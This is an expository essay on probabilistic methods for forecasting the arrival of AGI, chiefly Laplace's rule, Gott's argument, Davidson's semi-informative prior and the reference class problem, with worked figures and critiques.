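Davidson uses an example to show why a run of failures should change the estimate. Someone tosses a coin and, without revealing the result, sets up a button. If the coin landed heads, each press has an 80 percent chance of making a popping sound. If it landed tails, each press has a 1 percent chance. Before the first press, the chance of a pop is 40.5 percent. If the first press is silent, the probability of heads falls from 50 to 17 percent, and the chance of a pop on the second press falls to 14 percent. The button hasn't changed, but the estimate falls because silence was much more likely after tails.

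The same happens with years of AI research. Each possible hazard rate is constant, but a long wait without success is less likely under a high rate, so high rates lose probability and the average rate falls. The forecaster has learned that AI was harder to build than she thought, but she has no reason to think it has become harder since.

For a whole range of possible rates, the most convenient prior is the gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α−1) e^(−βλ) and whose mean is α/β. It describes someone who believes as if she had already watched for β years and seen α successes. To find her survival function, she averages the exponential over all the rates:

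S(t) = ∫ e^(−λt) f(λ) dλ = (β / (β + t))^α

Here f(λ) is the gamma density. The calculation is short because multiplying the density by e^(−λt) only changes β to β + t. For the same reason, updating on t years of failure gives another gamma distribution, with the same α and with β + t in place of β. Its mean is the new hazard rate:

hazard rate after t years = α / (β + t)

The forecaster whose horizon grew from 20 years in 1956 to 25 in 2026 has a gamma prior with α = 10 and β = 279. Its mean is a rate of 3.6 percent a year. The standard deviation of a gamma distribution is the mean divided by √α, so hers is 1.1 percentage points. By 2026 her estimated rate has fallen only to 2.9 percent. A second forecaster with the same horizon in 1956, but with α = 1 and β = 20, starts with a mean rate of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. After the same 70 years of failure, the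 second forecaster's estimate is 1.1 percent.

Both distributions that keep their shape are limits of this one. If β shrinks to zero, the prior contributes no years, the hazard rate becomes α/t, and the remaining wait follows a Pareto distribution. If α and β both grow without limit while their ratio stays fixed, the imaginary record becomes so long that real failures no longer change the estimated rate, and the wait becomes exponential. A horizon that stays at twenty years through decades of failure therefore implies near-certainty about the rate from the start.

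The result does not depend on the gamma distribution, which is used for convenience. After a long enough wait, only the lowest rates are still plausible, so the forecast depends on how much probability the prior gave to rates near zero. Any prior whose density near zero is finite and positive eventually leads to a Pareto distribution with α = 1. But if the forecaster rules out rates below 1 percent a year, her median remaining wait can never exceed 69 years.

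A recent model of an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up the research that improves it, has the same structure. In *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026), an explosion is certain if a growth exponent exceeds a critical value, but it takes longer the closer the exponent is to that value. If the exponent is fixed, the waiting time has an exponential tail due to chance alone, but if the exponent is uncertain and may lie just above the critical value, the tail is Pareto with α = 1. In an illustration that assumes the explosion will happen, the chance of waiting more than five years is 15 percent, and more than ten years, 7.4 percent. The inputs are not a forecast, but the example shows that ignorance about a fairly quick process can produce a long tail.

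All of this assumes that the true rate of success stays constant. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a post that explains Davidson's method, calls the idea that failed trials bring the field no closer to success "obvious nonsense". Another replies that models of invention and scientific publishing often make this assumption, treating each paper, patent or experiment as a lottery ticket with a similar chance of success.

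Davidson agrees that a constant rate of success is unrealistic and compares it with a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order. In that model the yearly chance of success starts very low, rises to a peak and then slowly declines. After a few decades the two models agree to within a factor of two, because a forecaster who doesn't know how many steps remain has to allow that there may be only one. Assuming a constant rate therefore causes the largest errors in the early years, where Laplace's rule was already least reliable.

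### Gott's random moment

Gott's argument, which produced the predictions about Broadway plays, leads to the same formula without mentioning rates. It began with a visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the Wall was eight years old. Gott reasoned that the visit came at no special time, so there was an even chance that it fell in the middle half of the Wall's life. If it fell at the start of that half, the Wall would last another three times its current age, and if it fell at the end, another third of its current age. Gott told a friend that there was an even chance the Wall would last between 2⅔ and 24 more years, and it came down 20 years later.

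More generally, suppose something has lasted T years and the present is equally likely to be any point in its life. It will last at least t more years if the present falls within the first T / (T + t) of that life. The chance of this is T / (T + t), or 1 / (1 + t/T).

In a 2020 LessWrong discussion, *Forecasting thread AI timelines*, one participant used this heuristic as a main consideration in forecasting AGI. Counting from 1956 and assuming that AGI would eventually arrive, the participant estimated a 25 percent chance that it would arrive within the next 21 years, a 50 percent chance within 64 and a 75 percent chance within 192. The thread's combined forecast had a median of 2047, 27 years away.

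Gott and Laplace arrive at the same formula because they make the same assumption in different terms, so their agreement should not be reassuring. A 1/λ prior over the hazard rate implies a prior density proportional to 1/T for the total wait. Adding a virtual success changes this to 1/T², as does Gott's assumption of a random moment. If the virtual success is hard to justify for AI, the random moment needs its own justification.

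The physicist Carlton Caves denies that it has one. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, which Caves wrote in 2000, tests Gott's rule on three cases in which the right answer is already clear:

- An atom stays in an excited state for twenty minutes on average, and it entered that state fifteen minutes ago. Gott's rule gives it a one in five chance of lasting another hour. The exponential gives one in twenty, and the fifteen minutes make no difference.
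- A woman is celebrating her fiftieth birthday. Gott's rule gives her an even chance of living past 100 and a one in three chance of living past 150.
- A prisoner knows that a timer will release poison gas after thirty minutes, and it now reads twenty. Gott's rule gives a two in three chance that at least ten minutes remain. The prisoner has exactly ten.

Caves finds two mistakes in Gott's argument. The first is that Gott goes from the probability of a thing's age given its total lifetime to the probability of its total lifetime given its age, without supplying the prior over total lifetimes that this step requires. P. Buch had already made this criticism in a letter to *Nature*. Gott replied in 1994 by adopting a prior proportional to 1/T, where T is the total lifetime. Physicists write this prior as dT/T and call it the Jeffreys prior, and Gott's rule does seem to follow from it.

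The other mistake is to think that arriving at a random moment adds evidence about how long the Wall will last. Someone who turns up at a truly random time will probably find no Wall, because nobody has built it yet or because it has already gone. Finding it there therefore favours longer lifespans, in proportion to the lifespan T. Learning that it is exactly eight years old then counts against longer lifespans by the same factor, since a longer lifespan contains more possible ages. The two effects cancel, leaving only the ordinary update from the Wall having already lasted eight years.

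On this analysis, using Gott's rule requires a prior proportional to 1/T², not the 1/T that Gott defended. Caves repeated the point in 2008, under the same main title, because papers that cited the first critique had not understood it. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* calls the derivation from 1/T "dead wrong", but not the rule itself. A 1/T² prior is appropriate when a forecaster cannot identify any time scale in the past or future of the thing being forecast. The rule therefore fails for an atom, which has a decay time, and for a person, who has a normal lifespan.

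Gott answered some of these objections. He argued that a prior with infinite total weight is acceptable if the resulting forecast is a proper distribution, and Caves agrees. Gott also conceded that the rule does not apply to exponential decay with a known rate, but said that it applies when the rate is unknown. This concession is important for AI because forecasters do not know the rate. They must still choose a prior for it, however, and the assumption of observing at a random moment does not help them choose.

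In 1999 Caves also collected the ages of 24 dogs belonging to colleagues and students, and proposed a bet to Gott on each of the six that were over ten years old. Caves bet $1,000 that the dog would not live to twice its current age, at odds of two to one in Gott's favour. Gott's rule gave each dog an even chance of living that long, which made the six bets worth an expected $3,000 to Gott. According to Caves, Gott replied "I don't do bets" and added that the rule applied only to a dog chosen at random from the whole sample. All six dogs had died by 2008. Caves accepts that about half the dogs in a sample chosen without regard to age will be in the first half of their lives, but nobody can use this to predict how long a twelve-year-old dog will live.

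A baseball example in the 2008 paper is closer to the wait for AI, since it concerns an event that has not happened for a long time. The Chicago Cubs had not won the World Series since 1908, and Gott's rule gave them an even chance of going another 99 years without a title. If each of the thirty clubs had an equal chance every year, the probability of a drought that long would be 3.5 percent. The Cubs won in 2016. One title is too little evidence to choose between the two methods, but a forecaster can at least base a rate on the number of clubs. She has no comparable basis for a rate for AI, which is the best argument for using a prior as vague as Gott's. Caves also makes a point that probably matters more, which is that current information about a play, such as its balance sheet, is usually more useful to a forecaster than its age.

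### More researchers near the end

The growth of the field gives the wait for AI at least one identifiable time scale. If the number of researchers keeps rising until AI arrives, most people who ever ask how long it will take will ask near the end of the wait. A researcher who reasons like Gott should then treat herself as a random researcher, rather than treat the present as a random year.

Davidson assumes, from recent data, that the number of AI researchers will grow by 11 percent a year until 2036. In a field that had always grown at that rate, total research would double about every 6.6 years. Half of all the research done before human-level AI arrived would fall in the last 6.6 years, however long the whole wait was. A researcher who assumed she was at a random point in that research would estimate a median remaining wait of 6.6 years, whether she made the estimate in 1976, 2006 or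 2026.

Even a forecaster who claims to know nothing about how much research AI needs can arrive at an exponential forecast. Laplace's rule gives the same result if each trial is a year of one person's work. Equal proportional increases in total research then have equal chances of success, and with steady growth each increase takes the same number of years. A forecaster could therefore repeat the same horizon for decades without knowing the yearly hazard rate in advance, if she counted effort instead of time and the field grew steadily.

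Her record would be poor, since in 1976 she would have given only about a 1 in 180 chance that the wait would last until 2026. The argument from a random researcher also has the fault that Caves found in the argument from a random moment, because she knows when she is living. Counting effort makes more sense as a causal claim, because more people working on human-level AI should develop it sooner. But doubling the number of researchers may not double progress. Switching from calendar years to researcher-years raises Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036 under Laplace's rule from 20 percent to 71 percent.

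### Fallenstein and Mennen's Pareto

Fallenstein and Mennen (2013) give three arguments in *Predicting AGI* for using the Pareto distribution to model when the remaining path to AGI will become clear.

Dimensional analysis provides one argument for a Pareto distribution. If a forecaster knows only how long the wait has lasted, that is her only quantity measured in years, so any forecast in years must be a multiple of it. The forecast is therefore scale-invariant, which implies a Pareto distribution but does not determine its shape parameter α.

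Another argument draws on stable distributions, which keep their shape when independent copies are added together. Apart from the normal distribution, they all have power-law tails like a Pareto distribution's. These heavy-tailed distributions would suit a path to AGI made up of many steps, any one of which might take longer than all the others combined. If the steps took roughly similar times, the total would be close to normal, so the argument depends on how much the research steps vary in duration.

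The remaining argument applies Laplace's rule to an unknown hazard rate, which gives a Pareto distribution with α = 1 as the trials become very short. This argument also assumes a virtual success, so it is questionable for the same reasons that assumption is.

A forecaster in 2013 who set α to 1 and counted from 1956 would give a 34 percent chance that the path becomes clear within thirty years and a 20 percent chance that it does so between 40 and 90 years after 2013. A machine-written abstract that circulates with the paper also gives 20 percent for the later period, but 13 percent for the first thirty years. No Pareto distribution can produce both figures, because its hazard rate only falls, so the 13 percent is probably an error.

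Davidson also recommends forecasting an earlier moment for any other event with clear precursors. For example, nobody has made the preparations for a colony on Mars, so it would be silly to use elapsed time to forecast one next year. But it might be reasonable to use elapsed time to forecast when the first unmistakable preparations will appear.

Fallenstein and Mennen's distribution covers the time until the path to AGI first becomes clear, so a forecast of AGI also has to include the time from then until AGI arrives. The time elapsed since 1956 is of little help in estimating that additional period. A forecaster who believes in 2026 that the remaining path is already clear can no longer use their Pareto distribution and has to estimate directly how long that path will take.

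## Davidson's semi-informative prior, step by step

Laplace's rule gives AI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year of research, and its worst forecasts follow from this assumption. Tom Davidson replaces that probability with a lower one based on the history of other technologies. His report, which Open Philanthropy published on 25 March 2021, is the fullest attempt to build a prior for AI in this way. It defines AGI as one or more computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost.

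Davidson asks what a forecaster who went into isolation in 1956 should believe about when AGI will arrive. Once a year she learns how many people are working on AI, how much computing power they use and whether AGI exists, but nothing else about what the machines can do. The prior is "semi-informative" because she may use general knowledge about ambitious research, but no knowledge of progress in AI. The main result is about an 8 percent chance that AGI arrives by 2036. Davidson uses that year because Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, in a 2016 post, gave transformative AI more than a 10 percent chance of arriving within twenty years.

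### Four inputs and a formula

The forecaster has to choose four things:

- The first-trial probability is the chance that the first unit of effort produces AGI, before she has seen any failures.
- The number of virtual successes sets how slowly failures lower her estimate.
- The start date is the year from which she counts failures.
- The trial definition says what one unit of effort is. The simplest choice is a calendar year.

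As with Laplace's rule, she acts as if she had already seen some imaginary trials. Suppose she imagines vN trials, of which v succeeded. The fraction of successes is 1/N, and this is her first-trial probability. After n real failures she has vN + n trials in all and still only v successes, so her estimate of p, the unknown chance that a trial succeeds, is

E(p) = v / (vN + n) = 1 / (N + n/v)

Laplace's rule is the case in which N is 2 and v is 1. The formula separates what she believed at the start (N) from what she has learned from failure (n/v). With one virtual success, her estimate halves after N failures, which means two failures if she starts at 1/2 and 300 if she starts at 1/300.

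With one virtual success, N − 1 is also the median number of trials until success, so her first-trial probability implies a median time to AGI. She can avoid Laplace's problem with trial length by keeping that median fixed when the length changes. If her median is 299 years, her first-trial probability is 1/300 when she counts years and 1/3,589 when she counts months. Either way, her chance of AGI within the first ten years is 3.2 percent.

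### The central case

Davidson's central case uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, one virtual success, a start in 1956 and calendar years as trials. The 1/300 comes from comparing AI with several reference classes, such as ambitious technologies that scientists set out to build. Davidson prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, and thinks it would be hard to justify anything below 1/3000 or above 1/50. (*Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* gives the best guess for this input as 4 percent, but that is the chance of AGI by 2036 that follows from it.)

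The chances of failure in successive years multiply and cancel, as they did for Laplace, so after n failures the chance of AGI within the next k years is k / (299 + n + k). For the next sixteen years this gives:

- 16/315, or 5.1 percent, in 1956
- 16/379, or 4.2 percent, in 2020, after 64 failures
- 16/386, or 4.1 percent, at the start of 2027, after 71 failures

Seventy-one years without AGI have lowered the estimate by one percentage point. The prior is the wide one described earlier, with a median of about 300 years. In 1956 the forecaster already gave an 81 percent chance that AGI would not arrive by 2027, so she has learned little from its absence.

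Other inputs give less stable forecasts. The table shows the chance of AGI within the next sixteen years, with one virtual success throughout.

| First-trial probability | Start date | At the start | 2020 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 1956 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 1956 | 5.1% | 4.2% | 4.1% |
| 1/300 | 2000 | 5.1% | 4.8% | 4.7% |
| 1/100 | 1956 | 13.9% | 8.9% | 8.6% |
| 1/100 | 2000 | 13.9% | 11.9% | 11.3% |
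| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1956 | 94% | 20% | 18% |

The failures since 1956 matter more at 1/100 than at 1/300, because the forecaster expected success sooner. Counting from 2000 removes most of those failures and raises her 2020 estimate from 8.9 to 11.9 percent at 1/100. At 1/300, the same change adds only about half a percentage point.

The table shows that decades of failure to build AGI greatly lower a forecast only if it started high. This weakens the common argument that AGI must be far off because people have tried for so long and failed. The forecaster who started at 1/1000 was at 1.6 percent before anyone had failed, and the failures have lowered that by only a tenth of a percentage point. Davidson concludes that anyone whose estimate for 2036 is well below 5 percent must have got most of that scepticism from something other than the failures, such as a belief that AGI was always going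 to take hundreds or thousands of years.

Laplace's rule reaches an estimate of 1/300 after 298 failures, and from then on the two forecasters make the same predictions. The central case is therefore equivalent to applying Laplace's rule with a start date of 1658 instead of 1956, which shows how much scepticism 1/300 implies.

### How fast to learn, and from when

The number of virtual successes expresses how sure the forecaster is about the difficulty of AGI before research begins. Davidson chooses it by checking which values lead to sensible updates. Suppose a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees a hundred years of failure. With a tenth of a virtual success, her estimate falls to 1/1100. That drop seems far too large, since a hundred failures in a row would happen about 37 percent of the time if the true rate were 1/100. With ten virtual successes, her estimate falls only to 1/110,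 which seems too small a drop. Ten would suit a forecaster who had seen many closely similar projects and knew how long they took. Davidson settles on a range from one half to one. The choice makes little difference in the central case, where the chance of AGI by 2036, as of 2020, is 3.6 percent with half a virtual success, 4.2 percent with one and 5.1 percent with ten.

The choice matters much more for whether forecasts can stay unchanged. The slowly changing prior described earlier, whose horizon grew only from 20 years in 1956 to 25 in 2026, corresponds to ten virtual successes and a first-trial probability of about 1/28. Both numbers are outside the ranges Davidson finds defensible, so a forecaster who accepts those ranges cannot keep saying that AI is about twenty years away.

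The start date is the year before which failure is very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Besides 1956, Davidson considers 1945, when the first digital computer appeared, and 2000, when computing power comparable to a human brain's first became affordable, at about a billion dollars. Someone could also count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have always tried to automate their work. Treating every year since then as an equal trial cuts the chance of AGI by 2036 to about 0.2 percent, whatever the first-trial probability.

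But technology advanced far more slowly in 5000 BC than it does now, so an ancient year should count for much less than a modern one. Davidson tries weighting each year by world population, by economic growth and by growth in French output per person, a rough measure of progress at the technological frontier. With these weights, the seven thousand years before 1956 count as only 139 to 220 trials, and the central estimate falls from 4.2 percent to about 3 percent. Even Laplace's first-trial probability of one half gives only 5 to 7 percent with the same weights.

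### Counting research instead of years

A year of AI research in 2020 involved many more people than a year in 1960. Davidson does not define a trial as a year of one person's work to account for this growth, because in a steadily growing field that definition leads to the exponential forecast described earlier, which even centuries of failure would not change. The definition also puts most of the probability in a narrow range of dates.

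The preferred trial is a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years so far. The justification starts from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. If A is the level of AI technology and L is the number of researchers, then

dA/dt = δ L A^φ

Here δ is a constant, and φ says whether past progress makes further progress easier (when it is positive) or harder (when it is negative). Dividing by A^φ and integrating over time shows that, as long as φ is below 1, A^(1−φ) is proportional to R, the total researcher-years so far. So

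A = k R^m, with m = 1 / (1 − φ)

for some constant k. A 1 percent increase in R therefore always improves the technology by the same percentage. If φ is 0.5, for example, m is 2 and the improvement is 2.01 percent. Davidson then assumes that each 1 percent improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, from which it follows that each 1 percent increase in R does too.

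The number of researchers rose exponentially during the twentieth century while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant, which is decent evidence that φ is below 1. The assumption about equal percentage improvements is more subjective. It suits someone who does not know even the order of magnitude of the research that AGI requires.

The forecaster now needs a first-trial probability for the new unit. Davidson assumes that 1/300 a year is right for a field growing at 4.3 percent a year, the average for American research from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown faster, at about 11 percent a year, judging by the number of peer-reviewed papers. A year of growth at 11 percent contains about two and a half times as many 1 percent increases as a year at 4.3 percent. The 64 years to 2020 therefore count as about 160 ordinary years of failure and the next 16 as about 40 ordinary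 years in which AGI might arrive. The chance of AGI by 2036 is

40 / (299 + 160 + 40) = 8 percent

This is nearly double the calendar-year estimate. Faster growth adds failures as well as opportunities, but when N is large the extra failures lower the estimate only slightly. The result depends on two uncertain growth rates. Estimates of the growth of AI research range from 3 to 21 percent a year, which give chances of 3.2 and 11 percent. If the ordinary rate is 8.6 percent instead of 4.3, the central estimate falls to 5.1 percent.

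### Counting compute

The third kind of trial is a 1 percent increase in the largest amount of computation (compute) used to develop a single AI system. Davidson starts with the amount of compute a dollar would buy in 1956. By 2020 the price of compute had fallen by a factor of about 10^11, and training OpenAI's language model GPT-3 had cost about $4.6 million, so the largest amount had gone through nearly eighteen tenfold increases in 64 years.

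Davidson expects the price of compute to fall another hundredfold by 2036. The most expensive training run by then would cost $100 million under a cautious assumption about spending and $100 billion under an aggressive one. The first implies 3.3 more tenfold increases in compute and the second 6.3.

The chance of success to attach to each increase is much less clear, and Davidson tries several methods. One method compares compute with research. OpenAI found that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given score on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, by a factor of 44 in seven years, or about five and a half halvings. Total AI research roughly doubled over the same period. Davidson therefore treats one doubling of research as worth about five doublings of compute, and gets a 7 percent chance of AGI by 2036 on the cautious assumption and 13 percent on the aggressive one.

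Two other methods take their numbers from biology. A human brain may perform the equivalent of 10^15 arithmetic operations a second, or about 10^24 over the first thirty years of life. The "lifetime" rule gives an even chance that AGI arrives by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations. The "evolution" rule gives an even chance by 10^41 operations, an estimate of all the computation in animals' nervous systems over the course of evolution. Its count starts at 10^21, enough to run a brain for two weeks, on the grounds that developers would have to run an AGI for at least that long to get it working.

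With $100 billion of spending, the evolution rule gives a 22 percent chance of AGI by 2036, against 16 percent for the lifetime rule, even though AGI probably needs 10^17 times as much compute under the evolution rule as under the lifetime rule. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 operations, close to the lifetime rule's median, so under that rule AGI already had an even chance of arriving by 2020, and its absence lowers the later estimate considerably. Under the evolution rule, reaching the median takes twenty tenfold increases in compute from the late start, and training runs had made only about two and a half. AGI's absence therefore lowers that estimate only slightly, and the 22 percent comes from 6.3 / (20 + 2.5 + 6.3).

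Davidson also tries a distribution that gives equal probability to each tenfold increase in compute from 10^21 to 10^41 and leaves a fifth of the probability for amounts above that. This gives 15 percent on the cautious spending assumption and 29 percent on the aggressive one. The average across all four methods and both spending assumptions is 15 percent. That is higher than the 4 percent for calendar years partly because compute is expected to grow quickly and partly because two of the methods use a late start date.

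### Weighting the rules

A forecaster who is unsure how to count trials can give each rule a weight. She then has to update the weights too, because the absence of AGI counts against any rule that made it likely by now. Davidson's central estimate starts with 30 percent on each kind of trial and 10 percent on AGI being impossible, and assumes that the largest training run will cost $1 billion by 2036. The 30 percent for compute is split among the comparison with research, the lifetime rule and the evolution rule. These inputs give approximately the following figures.

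| Rule | Starting weight | Chance of no AGI by 2020 | Weight in 2020 | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 30% | 82% | 33% | 4% |
| Researcher-years | 30% | 65% | 26% | 8% |
| Compute | 30% | 72% | 28% | 14% |
| AGI impossible | 10% | 100% | 13% | 0% |

Each weight in 2020 is the starting weight times the chance of no AGI by 2020, scaled so that the column adds up to 100 percent. Multiplying the last two columns and adding the results gives a little over 7 percent. Davidson's full calculation gives 7.5 percent, which the report rounds to 8. More than half of the total comes from the compute rules, although they have just over a quarter of the weight.

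The forecast rises slowly after that. According to *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, the combined distribution reaches 10 percent in about 2044 and 11 percent by 2050. By 2100 it reaches only 20 percent, partly because Davidson assumes that after 2036 the number of researchers will grow more slowly and spending on compute will stop growing.

The report's estimates of the probability of AGI by 2036 range from 1 to 18 percent. The low end combines a first-trial probability of 1/1000, half a virtual success, no weight on compute and a 20 percent weight on AGI being impossible. The high end combines a first-trial probability of 1/100, mostly late start dates, a 40 percent weight on compute and $100 billion of spending. Davidson considers both ends extreme because each combines several separate assumptions that push the estimate in the same direction. He says he chose the weights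 by intuition.

Giving some weight to the possibility that AGI is impossible lowers optimists' forecasts most, as it did in Haldane's version of Laplace's rule, and can even leave them below sceptics' forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent probability to AGI being impossible and the rest to the calendar-year rule. If her first-trial probability is 1/100, she gives AGI a 6.3 percent chance of arriving by 2036. If it is 1/10, she gives it only 5.9 percent, because the years without AGI have raised her probability that it is impossible to 67 percent. Davidson takes this as a strong reason to keep the first-trial probability below 1/20.

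### Spending since the report

The cautious spending assumption of $100 million for 2036 soon proved too low. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in 2023 that training GPT-4 had cost more than that. Companies seldom publish such figures, so the central assumption of $1 billion is harder to judge. But suppose that the largest training run reaches $1 billion by the start of 2027, nine years early.

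In a forecast made in 2020, faster spending can only raise the chance of AGI by 2036, because it adds trials before that date. By 2027, the extra trials so far have failed, and the chance depends on whether spending keeps growing. If spending stays at $1 billion, new trials come only from cheaper computation, and the compute rules together give about a 4 percent chance of AGI by 2036. If it rises to $100 billion, they give about 9 percent. They would give about 8 percent had spending followed Davidson's central path.

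The estimate from all the rules together changes less. It is about 3 percent if spending stops at $1 billion and a little over 4 percent if it continues to $100 billion, compared with 4 percent on the central path. All three figures are around half of the report's 8 percent, mainly because nine years remain until 2036 instead of the sixteen that the report covered. Davidson made a similar adjustment, to 4.6 percent, for readers who were sure that AGI would not arrive by 2025.

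### Objections

One objection is that no invention has a constant chance of success. As described earlier, Davidson replies that a model with several steps in order gives similar yearly chances after a few decades. A version in which the steps can come in any order shows how large the difference is. Suppose AGI requires two independent achievements, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100. The chance of having both within a century is then 25 percent, the same as for a single achievement at 1/300. The chance of having both is 15 percent by 2020 and 20 percent by 2036. Given that at least one was still missing in 2020, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4 percent, compared with 4.2 percent in the simple model. With a hundred achievements, it is 6.9 percent.

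The reply fails if the forecaster knows how many achievements are still missing. Suppose she knows that three independent achievements are missing and that people have been working on each since 1956. Even with Laplace's generous prior for each, the chance of getting all three by 2036 is 0.8 percent, compared with 20 percent if only one is missing. Independence is a very strong assumption, since it means that solving 997 other problems would give her no reason to expect the last three to be easy. Still, the example suggests that knowing what remains to be done matters far more than the exact shape of the prior.

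A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines* argues that there is no clear-cut first attempt at AGI, let alone one with a sensible probability of success that bears on later attempts, so the prior is "not even 'semi-informative', it is useless". The objection is less damaging than it sounds, because a forecaster can use the formula without picturing a first attempt. She can choose a median, or a chance of success within a century, and work backwards. But she still needs some grounds for that choice, and these have to come from the reference classes.

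Laplace's rule has done badly as a forecast, which is a reason to prefer Davidson's even though Laplace's is much simpler and its worst years are long past. In 1956, Laplace's rule put the chance of reaching 2027 without human-level AI at 1 in 72. A forecaster who gave the two rules equal weight in 1956 would have less than 2 percent on Laplace's by 2027.

The comparison is a little unfair to Laplace, because Davidson chose 1/300 after seeing 64 years of failure. The report avoids values much above 1/100 partly because the failures since 1956 would then push the forecaster too far towards thinking AGI impossible. A forecaster isolated in 1956 could not have reasoned this way. To the extent that this reasoning shaped the prior, Davidson counts the failures twice, once in choosing the first-trial probability and again in updating it, which would make the estimate too low.

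The judgments behind the inputs are also so rough that, as Davidson admits, a slightly easier or harder definition of AGI might well lead to the same first-trial probability. This is a serious limitation when definitions differ as much as those in recent surveys do.

The economist Robin Hanson, one of the report's reviewers, begins *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by saying that an ideal mathematical paper makes its assumptions clear in the abstract and introduction, while other papers leave readers to dig through the text for them. The published report lists its main inputs in an opening table, but readers would not guess from that table alone how much depends on the 4.3 percent growth rate for ordinary research, or on treating five doublings of compute as equal to one of research.

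Davidson deliberately gives the forecaster in isolation no information about what AI systems can do, and this is the model's largest omission. He warned in 2021 that it made the chances of AGI in the next few years too high, because the best systems were still a long way from AGI. The omission could now make those chances too low, because the model treats a year in which machines learned to do much of a programmer's work the same as a year in which they learned nothing, as long as neither year produced AGI.

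## Choosing a reference class for AI

Davidson's central estimate, a 1 in 300 chance of AGI in the first year of research, comes from comparing AI with other things people have tried to invent or discover. A set of past cases used for such a comparison is called a reference class, and the frequency of success within it gives a starting probability for the new case. Choosing the class is harder than the arithmetic that follows, because AI resembles many things with very different success rates.

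### One event, many classes

The logician John Venn described the difficulty in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. Any person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn imagined that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with consumption. A doctor then has to decide whether to send John Smith, an Englishman with consumption, to live there.

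The rules of probability can't settle this. Suppose each group has a thousand people and fifty people belong to both. Madeira could harm all fifty or help all fifty, and either result would fit both of Venn's frequencies. The doctor needs figures for English people with consumption, which can't be calculated from the other two frequencies.

In *The Theory of Probability* (1949), Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics. He acknowledged that there may be reliable statistics for each of two classes but none for their overlap, in which case the remedy is to collect more statistics.

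The narrowest reference class for human-level AI is attempts to build it. That class has one member, which is still in progress. To find a class with any statistics, a forecaster has to ignore some of AI's features. She gets one frequency if she groups AI with other things scientists have tried to build, and another if she groups it with other developments that changed most people's work. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics doesn't help her choose, because neither class contains the other.

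Alan Hájek's 2007 paper *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* argues that people who treat probabilities as degrees of belief also face the reference class problem, which some had thought affected only frequentists, who define probabilities as frequencies. They avoid it only if they put so few conditions on belief that their theory gives no guidance. A forecaster can call 1/300 her personal opinion, but to give a reason for it she has to choose a reference class.

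*Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can keep the problem small for someone who makes many predictions, although they cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million customers can check its predictions among smokers, among men, and among men who smoke, but nobody can check a prediction of a single arrival date this way.

### Where the outside view works

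To forecast from a reference class, a forecaster sets aside the details of the case in hand and looks at how similar cases turned out. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo called this the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells an example from Kahneman, who was on a team writing a new curriculum for Israeli high schools. The team's members estimated that they needed another 18 to 30 months. Someone asked the team's curriculum expert how comparable teams had done from the same stage. About 40 percent had given up, and the rest had taken between seven and ten years. The expert thought that this team was, if anything, slightly below average. They carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

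The expert had known about the other teams but hadn't used that knowledge until someone asked. Flyvbjerg found the same habit among planners of roads and railways. Of several hundred forecasts, none used a reference class. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 percent more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8 percent more, and roads 20.4 percent more. The forecasts did not improve over seventy years of records.

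Because these errors mostly go in the same direction, planners can correct for them. They choose a probability of staying within budget, then add the margin that would have given past projects that probability. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its other users. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) reports that Britain, using reference classes, beat its target probability of finishing within budget by 12 percent, while the United States fell short by 17 percent. This is modest evidence because the two countries differ in many ways, but it comes from forecasts that people could check.

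Flyvbjerg sets out three steps: choose a class of past projects broad enough for statistics but narrow enough to be comparable with the new one, find the distribution of outcomes in that class, and place the new project within it. For a railway, this means collecting the costs of finished railways. Even for such projects, *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) calls getting valid data on good comparisons the hardest and slowest part of the work.

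AI forecasters have trouble with all three steps. Flyvbjerg thinks the outside view helps most with projects that are new to the people planning them but use well-known technology, such as a city's first metro. Choosing a class is harder when the technology is unfamiliar, and a method based on precedent may miss unprecedented outcomes. Human-level AI is unfamiliar technology and, on many accounts, would be unprecedented. The method's good record with railways is therefore little evidence of how well it works for AI.

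### Davidson's four classes

Davidson uses four reference classes and describes the arguments from all of them as fairly weak. These are the classes from which Davidson could get a usable number, and they may not be the most relevant ones.

The evidence usually concerns decades, so it has to become a yearly chance. If a forecaster puts the chance of success within n years at P and uses one virtual success, Davidson's formula gives a first-trial probability of 1/N, where

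N = 1 + n(1 − P) / P

For example, a 25 percent chance within 100 years gives N = 1 + 100 × 3 = 301, or an annual chance of about 1 in 300.

#### Ambitious goals of a scientific field

Davidson thinks the most relevant class is ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. Such fields have an excellent record in areas from medicine to energy, and Davidson lists eleven successes, which took a median of 75 years. Experts regard AGI as possible in principle, and well-funded organisations are trying to build it, so it would be odd to give them almost no chance of success within a century. A 3 percent chance in 100 years gives a lower bound of about 1/3000. The conservative estimate is the 1/300 just calculated, and the optimistic estimate is about 1/50, which corresponds to an even chance within fifty years.

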